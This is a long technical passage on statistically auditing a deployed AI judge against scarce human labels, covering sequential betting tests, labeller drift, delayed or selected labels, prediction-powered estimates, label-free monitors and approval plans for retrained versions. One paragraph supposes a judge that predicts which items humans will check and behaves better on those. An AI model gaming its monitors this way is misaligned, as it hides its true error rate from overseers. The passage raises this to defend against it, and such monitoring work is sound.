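Random errors offset the measured rate from the true one by a constant amount, but a shift in the human standard looks like a decline in the judge. The largest body of evidence for such a shift comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one or vote that both are bad. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) examined 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an overall average of 17.1%.

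Visitors wrote their own prompts, so harder questions could have caused the rise. But the rise remained after controls for the prompt's language, content and difficulty, and was still 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts. Individual voters, identified by network address, also became harsher over time. The log contains no prompt or answer text, so unrecorded changes remain possible.

If labellers in the running example drifted at that speed, and every new rejection fell on an item the judge approves, measured disagreement would rise from 8% to 15% in about four months. Trained labellers with written guidelines may well drift more slowly than anonymous visitors. The share of decisive votes won by the stronger model didn't change in 2024, so a judge that picks the better of two answers is less exposed to this drift than one that approves or rejects single answers.

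Chen and colleagues also removed most of the drift. For each model, they estimated the monthly shift from pairs that didn't include that model and subtracted it from the votes on pairs that did. The average trend fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. An auditor can copy this by having people judge a fixed set of old items alongside the new ones.

### Relabelling old items

People are also often inconsistent when they label the same item twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers rated the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The reliability coefficient was only 0.59, where 1 would mean identical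 ratings. The average rating rose by 0.44 on a ten-point scale, but the 95% interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01. Despite the paper's title, this is stronger evidence of noise than of a common drift.

The auditor can separate noise from a changed standard by counting how many labels switch in each direction. If the standard is stable, labels should switch from "approve" to "reject" about as often as the reverse. A clear majority in one direction indicates that the standard has shifted, and the auditor can bet on the direction of each switch just as on a disagreement.

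This takes many repeats. Suppose labels have 5% random errors and people now reject 7% of items that they would once have approved. About 15% of labels then change on repeat, and 71% of those changes are to "reject". A bet on that share reaches 20 after about 34 changed labels, or 220 repeats. Those repeats would use the entire labelling budget for eleven days, or take nearly four months at two a day.

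A smaller check can easily miss a shift. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a stylistic habit in research papers, two annotators unknowingly relabelled 80 items each and gave 61 and 67 of them the same label as before. One annotator's use of the label "annoying" rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches labelled on different days. Among the 80 items this annotator labelled twice, two changed to "annoying" and none changed from it, which is too few to establish a shift.

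The old and new labels have to be comparable, so the auditor should draw the repeats at random from all old items, hide the earlier labels and mix the repeats with new work. If the repeats come only from past disagreements, corrected mistakes will look like a change of standard. The auditor also shouldn't compare a single new label with an old one that went through adjudication.

The time between two people's labels can affect how well they agree, even when the gap is short. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) found a kappa of 0.98 when different people labelled the same tweet within a minute of each other, but 0.65 when they labelled it more than a day apart. Two of the three annotators also gave long runs of the same label, which suggests that they had stopped reading carefully. An auditor who estimates labelling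 error only from labels given at nearly the same time may therefore underestimate it.

Sometimes the operator changes the human standard on purpose. At Netflix, reviewers noticed recurring problems that the agreement scores didn't show, such as explanations that met every criterion but were still confusing. In such cases, experts revise the labelling guidelines and retune the judge to match. The existing anchor labels still reflect the old guidelines, so a judge that correctly applies the new ones will appear to have got worse. People have to relabel the anchors under the new guidelines, and the auditor has to compute a new baseline, before the anchors can again show whether the judge has changed.

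## What happens when labels are late, selected or scarce?

The earlier calculations assume that the 20 daily labels are a random sample and all come back the same day. In practice, operators often get labels from complaints, wait weeks for the difficult ones, and have too few labels overall to reach a conclusion quickly.

### What a valid sample requires

The probability of labelling an item must not depend on what the label will be. Gao and colleagues also require the auditor to know this probability exactly and to keep it above a fixed positive minimum. The auditor decides whether a person labels each item by comparing its probability with an independent random number.

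Because the number that selects items for human checking is independent of everything else, the judge can't predict which items people will check. If a judge could predict this, it might disagree with people on 5% of the checked items and 15% of the rest. The audit would then report 5%, however many labels it collected. The operator can prevent this by recording the judge's verdicts before drawing the sample.

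### Labels from complaints and appeals

Suppose the judge in the running example has an acceptable disagreement rate of 8%, meaning human labelers would disagree with 800 of its 10,000 daily verdicts. Users complain about 10% of those 800 and 0.5% of the rest, which gives 80 + 46 = 126 complaints. If people label only the verdicts that drew complaints, they disagree with the judge on 63% of them. The alarm, which bets on a 15% disagreement rate, would then go off within about ten labels, even though the judge's overall rate is still an acceptable 8%.

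The auditor can't correct the 63% without knowing how often users complain about each kind of verdict, and those rates change. A redesigned complaint button could double the number of complaints even if the judge stayed the same.

Appeals have a worse problem if only people whose items the judge rejected can appeal, because a wrong approval then has no chance of getting a label and no correction can recover it. If an update makes the judge approve 700 more bad items a day, the number of appeals may even fall, which would make the judge appear to have improved.

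The auditor can still use complaints to decide which items to label. Items that drew complaints can have a higher chance of selection, as long as every other item keeps a known, positive chance.

### Weighting a sample that isn't uniform

Inverse-probability weighting corrects for unequal chances of selection by dividing each labelled result by the probability that a person would label it. Suppose a fifth of the items are hard, with a disagreement rate of 24%, and the rest are easy, with a rate of 4%. The overall rate is 0.2 × 24% + 0.8 × 4% = 8%.

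For each label, the auditor tosses a fair coin to choose between the two groups, then picks an item at random from the chosen group. The expected results after ten days and 200 labels are:

| Group | Verdicts in ten days | Labels | Disagreements | Verdicts each label represents | Estimated disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 20,000 | 100 | 24 | 200 | 4,800 |
| Easy | 80,000 | 100 | 4 | 800 | 3,200 |

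The unweighted rate is 28/200 = 14%, which would be close to the limit. The weighted estimate is 8,000 disagreements in 100,000 verdicts, or 8%.

The auditor can also use weights in a bet, by replacing D in the betting factors with a weighted disagreement. A hard item is 2.5 times as likely to get a label as it would be under uniform sampling, so a disagreement on it counts as 1/2.5 = 0.4. An easy item is 0.625 times as likely, so a disagreement on it counts as 1/0.625 = 1.6. The expected value of the weighted disagreement is still the overall disagreement rate.

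### When hard items come back last

A random sample stops being random if the auditor uses labels as they arrive and the labeling delay depends on the item. Suppose people label easy items the same day but take ten days to label hard ones. For simplicity, suppose also that each day's sample contains 16 easy items and 4 hard ones. If the judge disagrees with the human labels on 5% of the easy items and 55% of the hard ones, its overall disagreement rate is exactly at the 15% limit.

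For the first ten days, the auditor sees labels only for easy items, on which the judge and the human labels disagree about 5% of the time. The usual reassurance bet reaches 20 after about 68 such labels, so this judge typically passes on day five. The probability that it passes within ten days is at least 97%, although the test is supposed to limit that probability to 5%.

The next table compares several ways the auditor can avoid this, both for this judge and for the acceptable one, which has rates of 4% and 24%. The times are not corrected for overshoot.

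| Treatment of late labels | Probability of passing a judge at 15% | Typical day on which a judge at 8% passes |
|---|---|---|
| Use each label as it arrives | at least 97% | 4 |
| Process labels in sampling order | at most 5% | 17 |
| Wait for complete daily batches | at most 5% | 17 |
| Count missing labels as disagreements | at most 5% | 55 |

To process labels in sampling order, the auditor numbers the items when drawing them and updates the wealth only up to the first missing label. The wealth then takes the same sequence of values as it would without delays, only later. Ville's inequality covers the whole sequence, so the test is valid however far the labellers have got. But the auditor must not use a label's lateness to set λ for that item, since a long delay suggests that the item is hard.

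Waiting for complete batches is nearly the same method and is simpler when several people label in parallel. The auditor can't stop in the middle of a batch, which delays stopping by at most a day here. However, a single lost label can block either method forever.

Counting missing labels as disagreements lets the auditor use the other labels without waiting. The reassurance test keeps its guarantee because the substituted value is never below the true one. The test is very slow in this example because about 40 labels for hard items are always outstanding and all count as disagreements. In the alarm test, the cautious choice is to count missing labels as agreements.

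A sensible combination is to process labels in sampling order but set a deadline, and fill in the cautious value only for labels that miss it. If 2% of labels never arrive, a judge with a true rate of 8% will have a measured rate of about 9.8%. A reassurance bet tuned to that measured rate needs about 257 labels instead of 133, so paying someone to finish the difficult items may cost less than collecting another 124 labels.

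### Adding predictions to a few labels

The judge gives 10,000 verdicts a day and people check 20. A prediction-powered estimate also uses the other 9,980. Let m be a predicted probability that the judge and a person would disagree on an item. With uniform sampling, the estimate is

average of m over all items + average of (D − m) over the labelled items.

Suppose the predicted disagreement rate averages 8% over all items but 10% over 100 labelled ones, because the sample happens to contain more hard items. If people disagree with the judge on 11 of the 100, the estimate is 8% + (11% − 10%) = 9%. The term in parentheses corrects any bias in the predictions, so bad predictions make the estimate noisier but don't shift it on average.

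In many applications, the prediction is a model judge's verdict and the target is the quality of some other system. When the target is the judge's own rate of disagreement with human labels, the verdict is useless as a prediction, because assuming that the human label will match it sets m to 0 for every item and reduces the formula to the ordinary average of D. The auditor instead needs a prediction of where the judge errs, for example from a second model or from the judge's stated confidence.

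Gao and colleagues built such a predictor to measure how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro's choices match human votes on Chatbot Arena, which was about 62% of the time. They ran three cheaper judges on every item and trained a model on the labels collected so far to predict whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro would agree with the human vote.

### Prediction-powered e-values

Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025) put predictions into e-values. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, use a special case in which each labelled item gives its own estimate of the rate,

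Z = average of m over all items + (D − m)/r,

where r is the item's chance of selection relative to uniform sampling. The auditor uses Z in place of D in the betting factor. For the reassurance test, that factor becomes 1 + λ(0.15 − Z).

Zhou and colleagues prove that the error guarantee holds however poor the predictions are, as long as the auditor fixes m, r and λ before drawing the item and no label can make the wealth negative. The last condition is stricter than before because Z can lie well outside the range from 0 to 1.

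In the example with hard and easy items, knowing the two rates (24% and 4%) exactly lowers the variance of each label's estimate by only 9%, so the reassurance test needs about 120 labels instead of 133. A larger reduction requires a predictor that identifies individual mistakes, not just difficult kinds of work.

Zhou and colleagues cite a limit that Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved for estimating a model's accuracy. This kind of correction saves at most half of the labels if the model making the predictions is no more accurate than the model being evaluated. In an audit, a second judge must therefore be more accurate than the deployed judge to save more than half of the labels, and an operator who has such a judge might prefer to deploy it instead.

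### A prediction-powered alarm

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, add predictions to Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, which compares the running error with a baseline. At each step, the monitor receives a few labelled items and a larger number of unlabelled ones, and a second model predicts the missing labels. The error estimate for that step is

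η × (average predicted error on unlabelled items) + average of (true error − η × predicted error) on labelled items.

The factor η sets how much the estimate relies on predictions. At η = 0, it uses only the human labels. The best value of η rises with the covariance between true and predicted errors, so the monitor chooses η using data from the previous 60 steps. The estimate is unbiased for any η that the monitor fixes before using the new data.

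The rule for raising an alarm is the same as in the original test. Zhang and colleagues prove that the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays within the chosen limit, however good or bad the predictions are. Their method requires at least one human label at every step.

One test of the monitor used Qwen2-VL-2B, a small language model, to answer questions from several benchmarks. Each step had one labelled and 15 unlabelled questions, and harder questions began at step 200. The running error passed the allowed level at step 280. The prediction-powered monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for the labels-only monitor.

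Better predictors led to earlier alarms. With η fixed at 1, the average alarm came at step 528 with the weakest predictor, a three-billion-parameter model, and at step 461 with GPT-4.1. Adjusting η brought these averages forward to 509 and 450. Even the earliest of these averages was 170 steps after the error passed the allowed level. The experiments allowed a 25% probability of a false alarm, and lowering that to 5% would lengthen the delays.

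A second model isn't always necessary. In a test on images, Zhang and colleagues treated the deployed model's most probable answer as the label and measured how far its stated probabilities fell short of certainty. This raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 790 using labels alone. An auditor could use a judge's confidence in the same way, but the benefit depends on whether the judge is less confident when it is wrong.

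### Which items should people label?

Labels are most informative where the outcome is hard to predict. Gao and colleagues show that the variance of the estimate is smallest when the probability of labelling an item is proportional to the standard deviation of its result, given everything known beforehand. This rule, known as Neyman allocation, comes from survey sampling. Gao and colleagues estimate the standard deviations from earlier labels and keep every probability above the floor.

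On Chatbot Arena, their method needed about 870 labels on average to produce a confidence sequence ten percentage points wide. The best competing method, which mixes uncertainty-based and uniform sampling, needed about 1,100. This 21% reduction was measured in a setting where people could label a fifth of the 10,000 items, which is far more human labels than the running example has.

The choice of items accounts for only part of that saving. In simulations that varied only the sampling rule, the learned rule needed 10.4% fewer labels than uniform sampling at a width of six points. A model's doubt is a poor guide to how unpredictable the human label is, and the rules an operator would most obviously try rely on that doubt. Choosing items about which the cheap judges were undecided did no better than uniform sampling, and choosing items on which they disagreed with one another did markedly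 worse.

Gao and colleagues also tested a rule from Sfyraki and Wang (2026) that adjusts the labelling probability as results come in. In the same simulations, it needed 1,121 labels to reach a width of ten points, compared with 880 for uniform sampling with predictions. Hsu and Shekhar likewise found that uniform sampling sometimes beat more adaptive rules when they evaluated language models on fixed sets of questions.

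The gains look larger when the auditor draws from a fixed pool, such as a month of stored verdicts. *CELEUS* draws items without replacement and fills in predicted results for the rest. It reports reaching its target precision with 54–62% fewer evaluated items than the comparison methods. Predictions from small surrogate models reduced the number of evaluated items by 10–23% relative to a version without them.

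### Why the lowest variance can give a slow test

Neyman allocation rarely selects items with confident predictions. Zhou and colleagues show that this can slow a sequential test badly, because a surprising label on a rarely selected item has a very large weight. The auditor has to keep λ small enough that the wealth would stay positive after such a label, even if one never occurs.

Their own problem is to test whether a model update changed accuracy. An outcome is 1 if only the new version answers a question correctly, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a judge gives a 99% probability that only the new version is right on one question, and on another gives each version a 40% probability of being the only one that is right. Neyman allocation selects the first question about a sixth as often as the second. But the first outcome could fall nearly 2 below its prediction, so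 the first question restricts the bet about eleven times as much as the second.

The same thing can happen in the reassurance test. If easy items got only a tenth of the labels and the test used no predictions, a disagreement on an easy item would count as 8, and λ could be at most 0.13. The test would then need at least 336 labels on average to pass a judge at 8%, compared with 133 under uniform sampling.

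Less extreme choices have mixed effects. The table uses the best λ in each case, ignores overshoot, and assumes predicted rates of 24% on hard items and 4% on easy ones. These predictions are correct except in the alarm column, where the actual rates have risen to 45% and 7.5%, or 15% overall.

| Choice of items | Labels for an alarm at 15% | Labels for reassurance at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, no predictions | 111 | 133 |
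| Uniform, with predictions | 97 | 120 |
| A quarter of labels from the hard fifth, with predictions | 87 | 115 |
| Half of labels from the hard fifth, with predictions | 75 | 146 |

Compared with uniform sampling, taking half of the labels from hard items speeds up the alarm but slows reassurance, even though it estimates the rate more precisely. The alarm result assumes that most of the new errors fall on hard items. If the decline were mainly in easy items, the same choice could delay the alarm.

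Zhou and colleagues instead choose the selection probabilities that make the wealth grow fastest. Their rule selects each item with a probability at least proportional to how far its outcome could move against the bet. In simulations with 3,000 questions, Neyman allocation needed on average 6.5 times as many labels as this rule, and uniform sampling with predictions needed 1.16 times as many.

In the hardest simulated case, Neyman allocation performed worse as the judge became more accurate. Its label count rose from 1,426 at 93.3% accuracy to 2,743 at 99.9%. With the new rule, the count fell from 1,535 at 84.1% accuracy to 518 at 99.9%.

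Zhou and colleagues also replayed updates of real models on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. Neyman allocation needed 9.5 times as many labels as their rule. Uniform sampling needed 5.4 times as many without the judge and 1.4 times as many with it. Most of the benefit therefore came from the judge's predictions, and an operator can get it without choosing items adaptively.

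Their proof shows that the rule minimizes the number of draws as the allowed error approaches zero, so it doesn't guarantee the fewest labels when the allowed error is 5%. The rule's speed, but not its validity, also depends on the predicted probabilities. When Zhou and colleagues made the judge severely overconfident, the rule needed almost twice as many labels as a version that corrected the probabilities using the labels collected so far.

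For an audit with 20 labels a day, uniform sampling with predictions seems the best starting point. The operator can move a modest share of the labels towards hard items once earlier labels show where the judge errs.

### Monitoring without any labels

In some uses, labels arrive too late to help. A bank may not learn for years whether a borrower will repay a loan. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace the missing labels with a second model that estimates the error of the first:

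1. Train the second model on labelled data to predict the size of the first model's errors.
2. On further labelled data, choose a threshold above which the predicted error usually indicates a large true error.
3. In deployment, track the share of items above the threshold with a confidence sequence.
4. Raise the alarm when that share is clearly higher than the earlier share of large errors plus a tolerance.

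The second model only has to separate large errors from small ones, which is easier than predicting their size. Amoukou and colleagues tested this on four tabular datasets, including house prices and bicycle rentals. Their error predictors explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors, but the thresholds still caught between 40% and 90% of the large errors. In deployment, usually less than a quarter of the flagged items were false positives, though the share reached 40% for some shifts.

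The false-alarm guarantee assumes that the average share of items the second model flags by mistake is never higher during deployment than before it. Nobody can check this without labels. Amoukou and colleagues don't claim that the assumption always holds exactly, but they found only small violations in realistic tests.

Suppose a judge disagrees with human labels on 8% of items, and the second model flags 7% of items, 5.6% correctly and 1.4% by mistake. Users then start sending longer questions, which the second model misclassifies as difficult. If false flags rise from 1.4% to 8.4% of items, the flagged share doubles to 14% and may set off the alarm, even though the change is harmless.

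A missed decline is more worrying, and the assumption doesn't rule it out. If the provider updates the judge and disagreement rises to 15% on items that look ordinary, the second model may still flag 7%. It would also miss a shift to a stricter human standard if the items and the judge's verdicts stayed the same. In the image experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a label-free monitor of a different design never raised an alarm during the test, while both monitors with labels did.

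Label-free monitoring can use all 10,000 daily verdicts, so it may detect a change in the work sooner than 20 labels would. An alarm is a good reason to collect more human labels, but the lack of one is not reassuring, because the monitor's error predictor was trained on the judge's past mistakes and may miss new ones.

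## What should happen when the audit reaches a decision, or fails to?

When a sequential test stops, the auditor may know, for example, that the disagreement rate is above 8%. The operator still has to decide what to do, and may find reasons to keep a convenient judge after seeing the result. A plan written before the first label arrives should therefore specify what to do for each possible result, including an inconclusive one.

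*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) describes a US Food and Drug Administration proposal for handling the same problem in medical software. A manufacturer would list the changes it expects to make to a learning algorithm and how it will test them. Once the agency has approved this procedure, the manufacturer could deploy any change that passes those tests without asking again.

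### Which result justifies which action?

| Action | Null hypothesis to reject first | Mistake it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep relying on the judge | its disagreement rate is 15% or more | false reassurance |
| Collect more labels | none | wasted labelling |
| Send one class of items to people | the rate in that class is within its own acceptable level | needless human review |
| Return to the previous version | the new version disagrees with people no more often than the old one | giving up a harmless or better version |
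| Start retraining | the current rate is 8% or less | wasted work |
| Put a retrained version into use | the new version's rate is 15% or more | false reassurance |

Rolling back the judge requires a direct comparison of the old and new versions on current work. An alarm from the anchor set (old labelled items that the judge rescores) shows only that the judge has changed, and the change may be an improvement.

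The plan also has to cover a judge at about 11%, for which both tests can correctly reject their nulls. One reasonable rule is to keep using such a judge, because it is below the limit, and start work on a better one.

Operators can also limit how often they take drastic steps. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) describes software that tracks the probability of each type of drift and chooses the most useful action within its budget. It imposes a cooldown, or minimum wait, between heavy interventions. In the running example, a cooldown of a week or two after retraining would leave time to collect labels for the new version.

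### Why an alarm does not show that retraining will help

An alarm is evidence about the current judge. Whether retraining helps depends on the new judge's disagreement rate, and the labels collected so far provide no evidence about that rate because the new judge doesn't exist yet. Podkopaev and Ramdas accordingly treat their alarm as a reason to consider retraining or re-evaluating a model. They contrast this with a proposal by Vovk and colleagues to retrain after any shift in the data, even a harmless one.

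The right repair depends on the cause of the alarm. If the provider's update damaged the judge, going back to the old version may be quicker than retraining. If the disagreement comes from mistaken human labels, retraining the judge can't properly fix it.

Retraining can also appear to work when it has had no effect. In the audit worked by hand earlier, the observed rate at the alarm was 29%, which the stopping rule had inflated. Suppose the true rate was 15% and retraining left it there. The observed rate over the next hundred labels would then be about 15%, and the operator might conclude that retraining had halved the rate.

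### What a delay costs

The judge gives 10,000 verdicts a day, so people would contest 700 more of them a day at a disagreement rate of 15% than at 8%. The SPRT needs about 98 labels on average to detect a judge at 15%, which takes about five days at 20 labels a day. By then the judge has given about 3,500 extra contested verdicts, or 35 for every label the auditor waits for. If the judge declines after a long good record, the restarted bets with a threshold of 10,000 take about 341 labels to detect it, by which time it has given about 12,000 extra contested verdicts.

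These figures help to set the labelling rate. Suppose a label costs c and an extra error costs h, and the judge declines once every T days on average. If detection takes N labels and the operator collects L a day, the average daily cost is

cL + (N/L) × 700h/T.

The first term is the cost of labelling and the second is the cost of delay. Their sum is smallest at L = √(700Nh/(cT)). With N = 341 and one decline a year, this is about 26 labels a day if an extra error costs as much as a label, 8 if it costs a tenth as much, and 81 if ten times as much. The running example's 20 labels a day would minimize the total cost if an error costs about 60% as much as a label. A rough estimate of the costs is good enough because L changes only with the square root of their ratio.

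The alarm threshold involves a similar trade-off. GLIDE's documentation notes that a smaller false-alarm allowance delays alarms. In the running example, halving the allowance adds about 26 labels, and so about 900 extra errors each time the judge really is bad. If a share q of audited judges are at 15% and the rest at 8%, and a false alarm costs F, the total cost is smallest when the allowance is roughly

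α = [q/(1 − q)] × 1,300h/F.

If one judge in ten is bad, a 5% allowance for false alarms is right when a false alarm does as much harm as 2,900 extra errors. For an action that does a tenth as much harm when the alarm is false, the allowance could be as high as 50%.

Different actions can therefore have different thresholds. A single alarm wealth can serve them all, because Ville's inequality limits the probability of reaching each threshold separately. The table gives average figures for a judge at 15% from the start, ignoring overshoot:

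| Alarm wealth | Possible action | Chance of ever reaching it at 8% | Labels | Days | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | label more | at most 20% | 60 | 3 | 2,100 |
| 20 | send risky items to people | at most 5% | 111 | 5.5 | 3,900 |
| 200 | withdraw the judge | at most 0.5% | 196 | 10 | 6,900 |

### Labelling more as the evidence builds

Instead of stepping up labelling at one threshold, the operator can increase it gradually. Li sets the probability of labelling item i to

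π₀ + (1 − π₀) × min(wealth before item i / threshold, 1).

The probability starts near a floor π₀ and reaches 1 as the wealth reaches the alarm threshold.

The test stays valid because this probability depends only on earlier labels. Whatever the wealth, the next labelled item is random, so an acceptable judge has at most an 8% chance of disagreeing with its human label. Checking sooner speeds up the bets but doesn't make them favourable. This argument holds only if the null hypothesis is that the disagreement rate is at most 8% at every moment. If the null concerns the average rate over time, the auditor has to weight the labels, because the rule collects more of them in weeks when the judge disagrees more often.

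People can't label all 10,000 items a day, so the running example needs a limit on daily labels. Suppose the operator collects 20 + 80 × (wealth/20) labels a day, up to 100. That is 24 labels a day at a wealth of 1, and 60 at a wealth of 10. With the bet on a 15% error rate, a judge with that error rate would set off the alarm after about 2.9 days instead of 5.5, if the operator adjusted the labeling rate continuously and the wealth grew at its average pace. The extra errors would fall from about 3,900 to 2,000.

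The rule requires few labels while the judge is acceptable, because the expected wealth is then at most 1 and the expected number of labels on any day is at most 24. After a long good record, though, a single bet's wealth is close to zero, so the labelling rate would stay at the floor even if the judge got worse. In that case, the operator should base the rule on one of the restarted statistics.

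Li tested the rule on a decline in one kind of item, using simulated streams like those in the anchor experiments. The costly labels again came from the stronger judge, not from people, while a cheap judge scored everything. Cost is relative to having the stronger judge score every item:

| Labelling rule | Cost | Declines missed | Median delay when detected, in items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising from a floor of 2% | 21% | 95% | 750 |
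| Rising from a floor of 5% | 23% | 82% | 710 |
| Rising from a floor of 10% | 28% | 53% | 706 |
| Fixed at 10% | 24% | 98% | 789 |
| Fixed at 20% | 33% | 50% | about 660 |
| Fixed at 30% | 43% | 28% | about 585 |
| Every item | 100% | 2% | 327 |

No rule raised a false alarm. With a 10% floor, the rising rate missed about as many declines as a fixed rate of 20% and cost less, particularly while nothing was wrong (24% against 33%). But it was slower, and Li calls the result on this faint decline a tie. The floor matters most, since wealth can't grow without labels. With a 1% floor, the rule never detected the decline.

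Li also tried a rule that collected more labels when the cheap judge's score was near the acceptable level. It caught every decline but cost almost 90% as much as scoring everything. Another published rule used the cheap judge to predict how fast the evidence would grow. That judge's scores were too high, so the prediction was always zero and the rule never collected extra labels.

### When the audit reaches no decision

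Some audits end without enough evidence either way, and some stall because the labellers are busy. If the judge stays in use in these cases, an operator could keep a bad judge by neglecting to label. A safe plan therefore withdraws the judge's authority unless the judge has passed the reassurance test by a deadline.

With a deadline of 15 days, or 300 labels, about 7% of judges at 8% would fail to pass in time. So would slightly more than half of judges at 11%, which the operator may regret because those judges are below the limit. Like the cap on an SPRT, the deadline can't make false reassurance more likely. The plan should also set a minimum supply of labels, such as 100 in any ten days, and treat a shortfall like a missed deadline.

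A pass should also expire, because it rests on labels from a judge and a stream of work that may both change. If a pass lasts 30 days, the operator can start the next audit on day 15, with the audit's wealth reset to 1. A judge that stays at 15% will then pass at most one audit in twenty on average. A new version of the judge or a new kind of work should end the pass early. Without an expiry date, a decline that the alarm misses causes 21,000 extra errors a month for as long as the judge stays in use.

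### The precedent of election audits

Risk-limiting election audits use this kind of default. Officials compare a random sample of paper ballots with the reported result and keep enlarging the sample until the evidence for the result is strong enough. If it never is, they count every ballot by hand. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) defines the "risk" as the maximum chance that there is no full count when the reported outcome is wrong.

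The null hypothesis is therefore that the reported winner lost, just as the reassurance test's null is that the judge is bad. *RiLACS* (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021) carries out such audits with confidence sequences. It scores a vote for the reported winner as 1, a vote for the loser as 0 and an invalid ballot as one half. The reported winner won if the average over all ballots is above one half, so the officials can stop once the whole interval lies above one half.

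An election has a finite number of ballots, and the bets take account of those not yet examined. The same method would work for a fixed batch of judge verdicts. Suppose the batch has 1,000 verdicts and the null hypothesis is that people would disagree with at least 150. If the first 400 labels contain only 20 disagreements, the remaining 600 must contain at least 130 for the null to hold. The next bet is therefore against a disagreement rate of 21.7% instead of 15%, so each further agreement is stronger evidence against the null.

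Election officials can stop sampling and order a full count at any time, for any reason, without increasing the risk. Some audits set a maximum sample size. According to *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (2020), these audits become full counts if they reach that size without stopping. An operator could likewise send work to people early, on suspicion alone.

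Election officials who audit several contests, and confirm the results only when every contest passes, can test each one at the full error level, because they can confirm a wrong result only if that contest wrongly passes its own test. An operator who clears a judge only if it passes in all ten classes of work can likewise allow a 5% chance of error in each class, without dividing the 5% among the classes as separate alarms require. *Risk-Limiting Audits for Parliamentary Majorities* (2026) extends the approach to claims about many contests together, such as whether a party won at least 272 of the 543 seats in India's lower house.

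A full hand count covers a fixed set of ballots and settles an election by definition. Full human review of a judge is harder to complete and less conclusive, because the judge keeps giving verdicts and human labels contain mistakes. The operator in the running example has people to check only 20 of 10,000 daily verdicts, so a plan that defaults to human review must say who will do it. A workable default might send the 100 most dangerous items a day to reviewers kept on call for this purpose, and hold back or reject other risky items until the judge passes the audit.

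### Testing a retrained judge

After repairing a judge, the operator has to restart both tests at a wealth of 1, with labels that were not used in the repair. Labels that were used in it can't be used to certify the judge, just as anchors are no longer useful once a judge has trained on them. The old wealth can't be carried over either, because it applies only to the old version.

Fresh labels may arrive quickly if people are already reviewing more items by default. The reassurance test needs 133 labels on average, which would take less than two days to collect at 100 randomly chosen items a day. The new version can judge these items without its verdicts taking effect. But if people review only dangerous items, the audit can certify the judge only on dangerous items.

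When new labels are very scarce, some developers test successive versions on the same data. They learn something about the test set from each result, so later versions can become fitted to it. To counter this, *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) describes reporting results only on a coarse scale and applying a Bonferroni correction for the number of versions. It also develops less strict corrections that account for the similarity between versions. In its experiments, these allowed a substantially larger number of beneficial changes to be approved.

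Choosing the best of several candidates biases the result even on fresh labels. Suppose five retrained versions all have a true rate of 15%, and each is tested on its own sample of 100 labels. The lowest of the five observed rates averages about 11%. If the operator runs five independent reassurance tests at the 5% level, the chance that at least one bad version passes can be as high as 23%.

The operator can avoid this by choosing one candidate with the repair labels and certifying only that one with new labels. Alternatively, the operator can test all five on the new labels and raise the threshold from 20 to 100, which adds about 71 labels for a judge at 8%. Each human label can be used for all five candidates, because they can all judge the same item. With this second method, a good candidate can still pass even if another looked better on the repair labels.

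### Sharing the error allowance among versions

If an operator tests ten bad versions in succession at 5% each, the chance of approving at least one of them can reach 40%. To keep the total at α however many versions follow, the operator can give version k an allowance of α/(k(k + 1)). Since 1/(k(k + 1)) = 1/k − 1/(k + 1), these shares add up to α. With α = 5%:

| Version | Allowance | Wealth needed to pass | Average labels if its rate is 8% |
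|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 40 | 164 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 120 | 213 |
| 3 | 0.42% | 240 | 243 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 2,200 | 342 |

The tenth version needs about twice as many labels as the first, although its allowance is 55 times smaller. The count has to include every version the operator tested, even those that failed. An operator who updates the judge every week might prefer to control the expected share of approvals that are wrong. Zhou and colleagues point to e-LOND, a procedure that does this with e-values from successive updates.

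Sharing the allowance doesn't prevent a slow decline if the operator compares each version only with the one before. If each new version may be up to two points worse than the current one, four approvals could take the rate from 8% to 16%, even if every test reached the right conclusion. Feng and colleagues call this "bio-creep", a term from drug trials. It occurred regularly in their simulations when a policy tested each change at a fixed level without controlling the error over the whole series. Their own policies controlled it and still approved most of the useful changes, though only in the simple setting of an unchanging population. For a model judge, the fixed 15% limit is a further safeguard.

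### Improved, worse or about the same

An operator choosing between the current judge and an update may mainly want to know whether the change matters. Zhou and colleagues' test of model updates can be used for this. It scores each item 1, −1 or 0, and the average score θ is the change in accuracy. Given a tolerance δ, the update counts as improved if θ > δ, worsened if θ < −δ, and negligible otherwise.

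The method runs four tests on the same labels:

| Decision | Null hypotheses to reject |
|---|---|
| Improved | θ ≤ δ |
| Worsened | θ ≥ −δ |
| Negligible | θ ≥ δ and θ ≤ −δ |

Each test must reach a wealth of 2/α, which is 40 when α is 5%. If the true change is zero, for example, the two possible mistakes are declaring an improvement and declaring a decline. Each has a probability of at most α/2, so the probability of making either mistake is at most α. The same bound holds for any other value of θ, and the operator may stop at any time without a decision.

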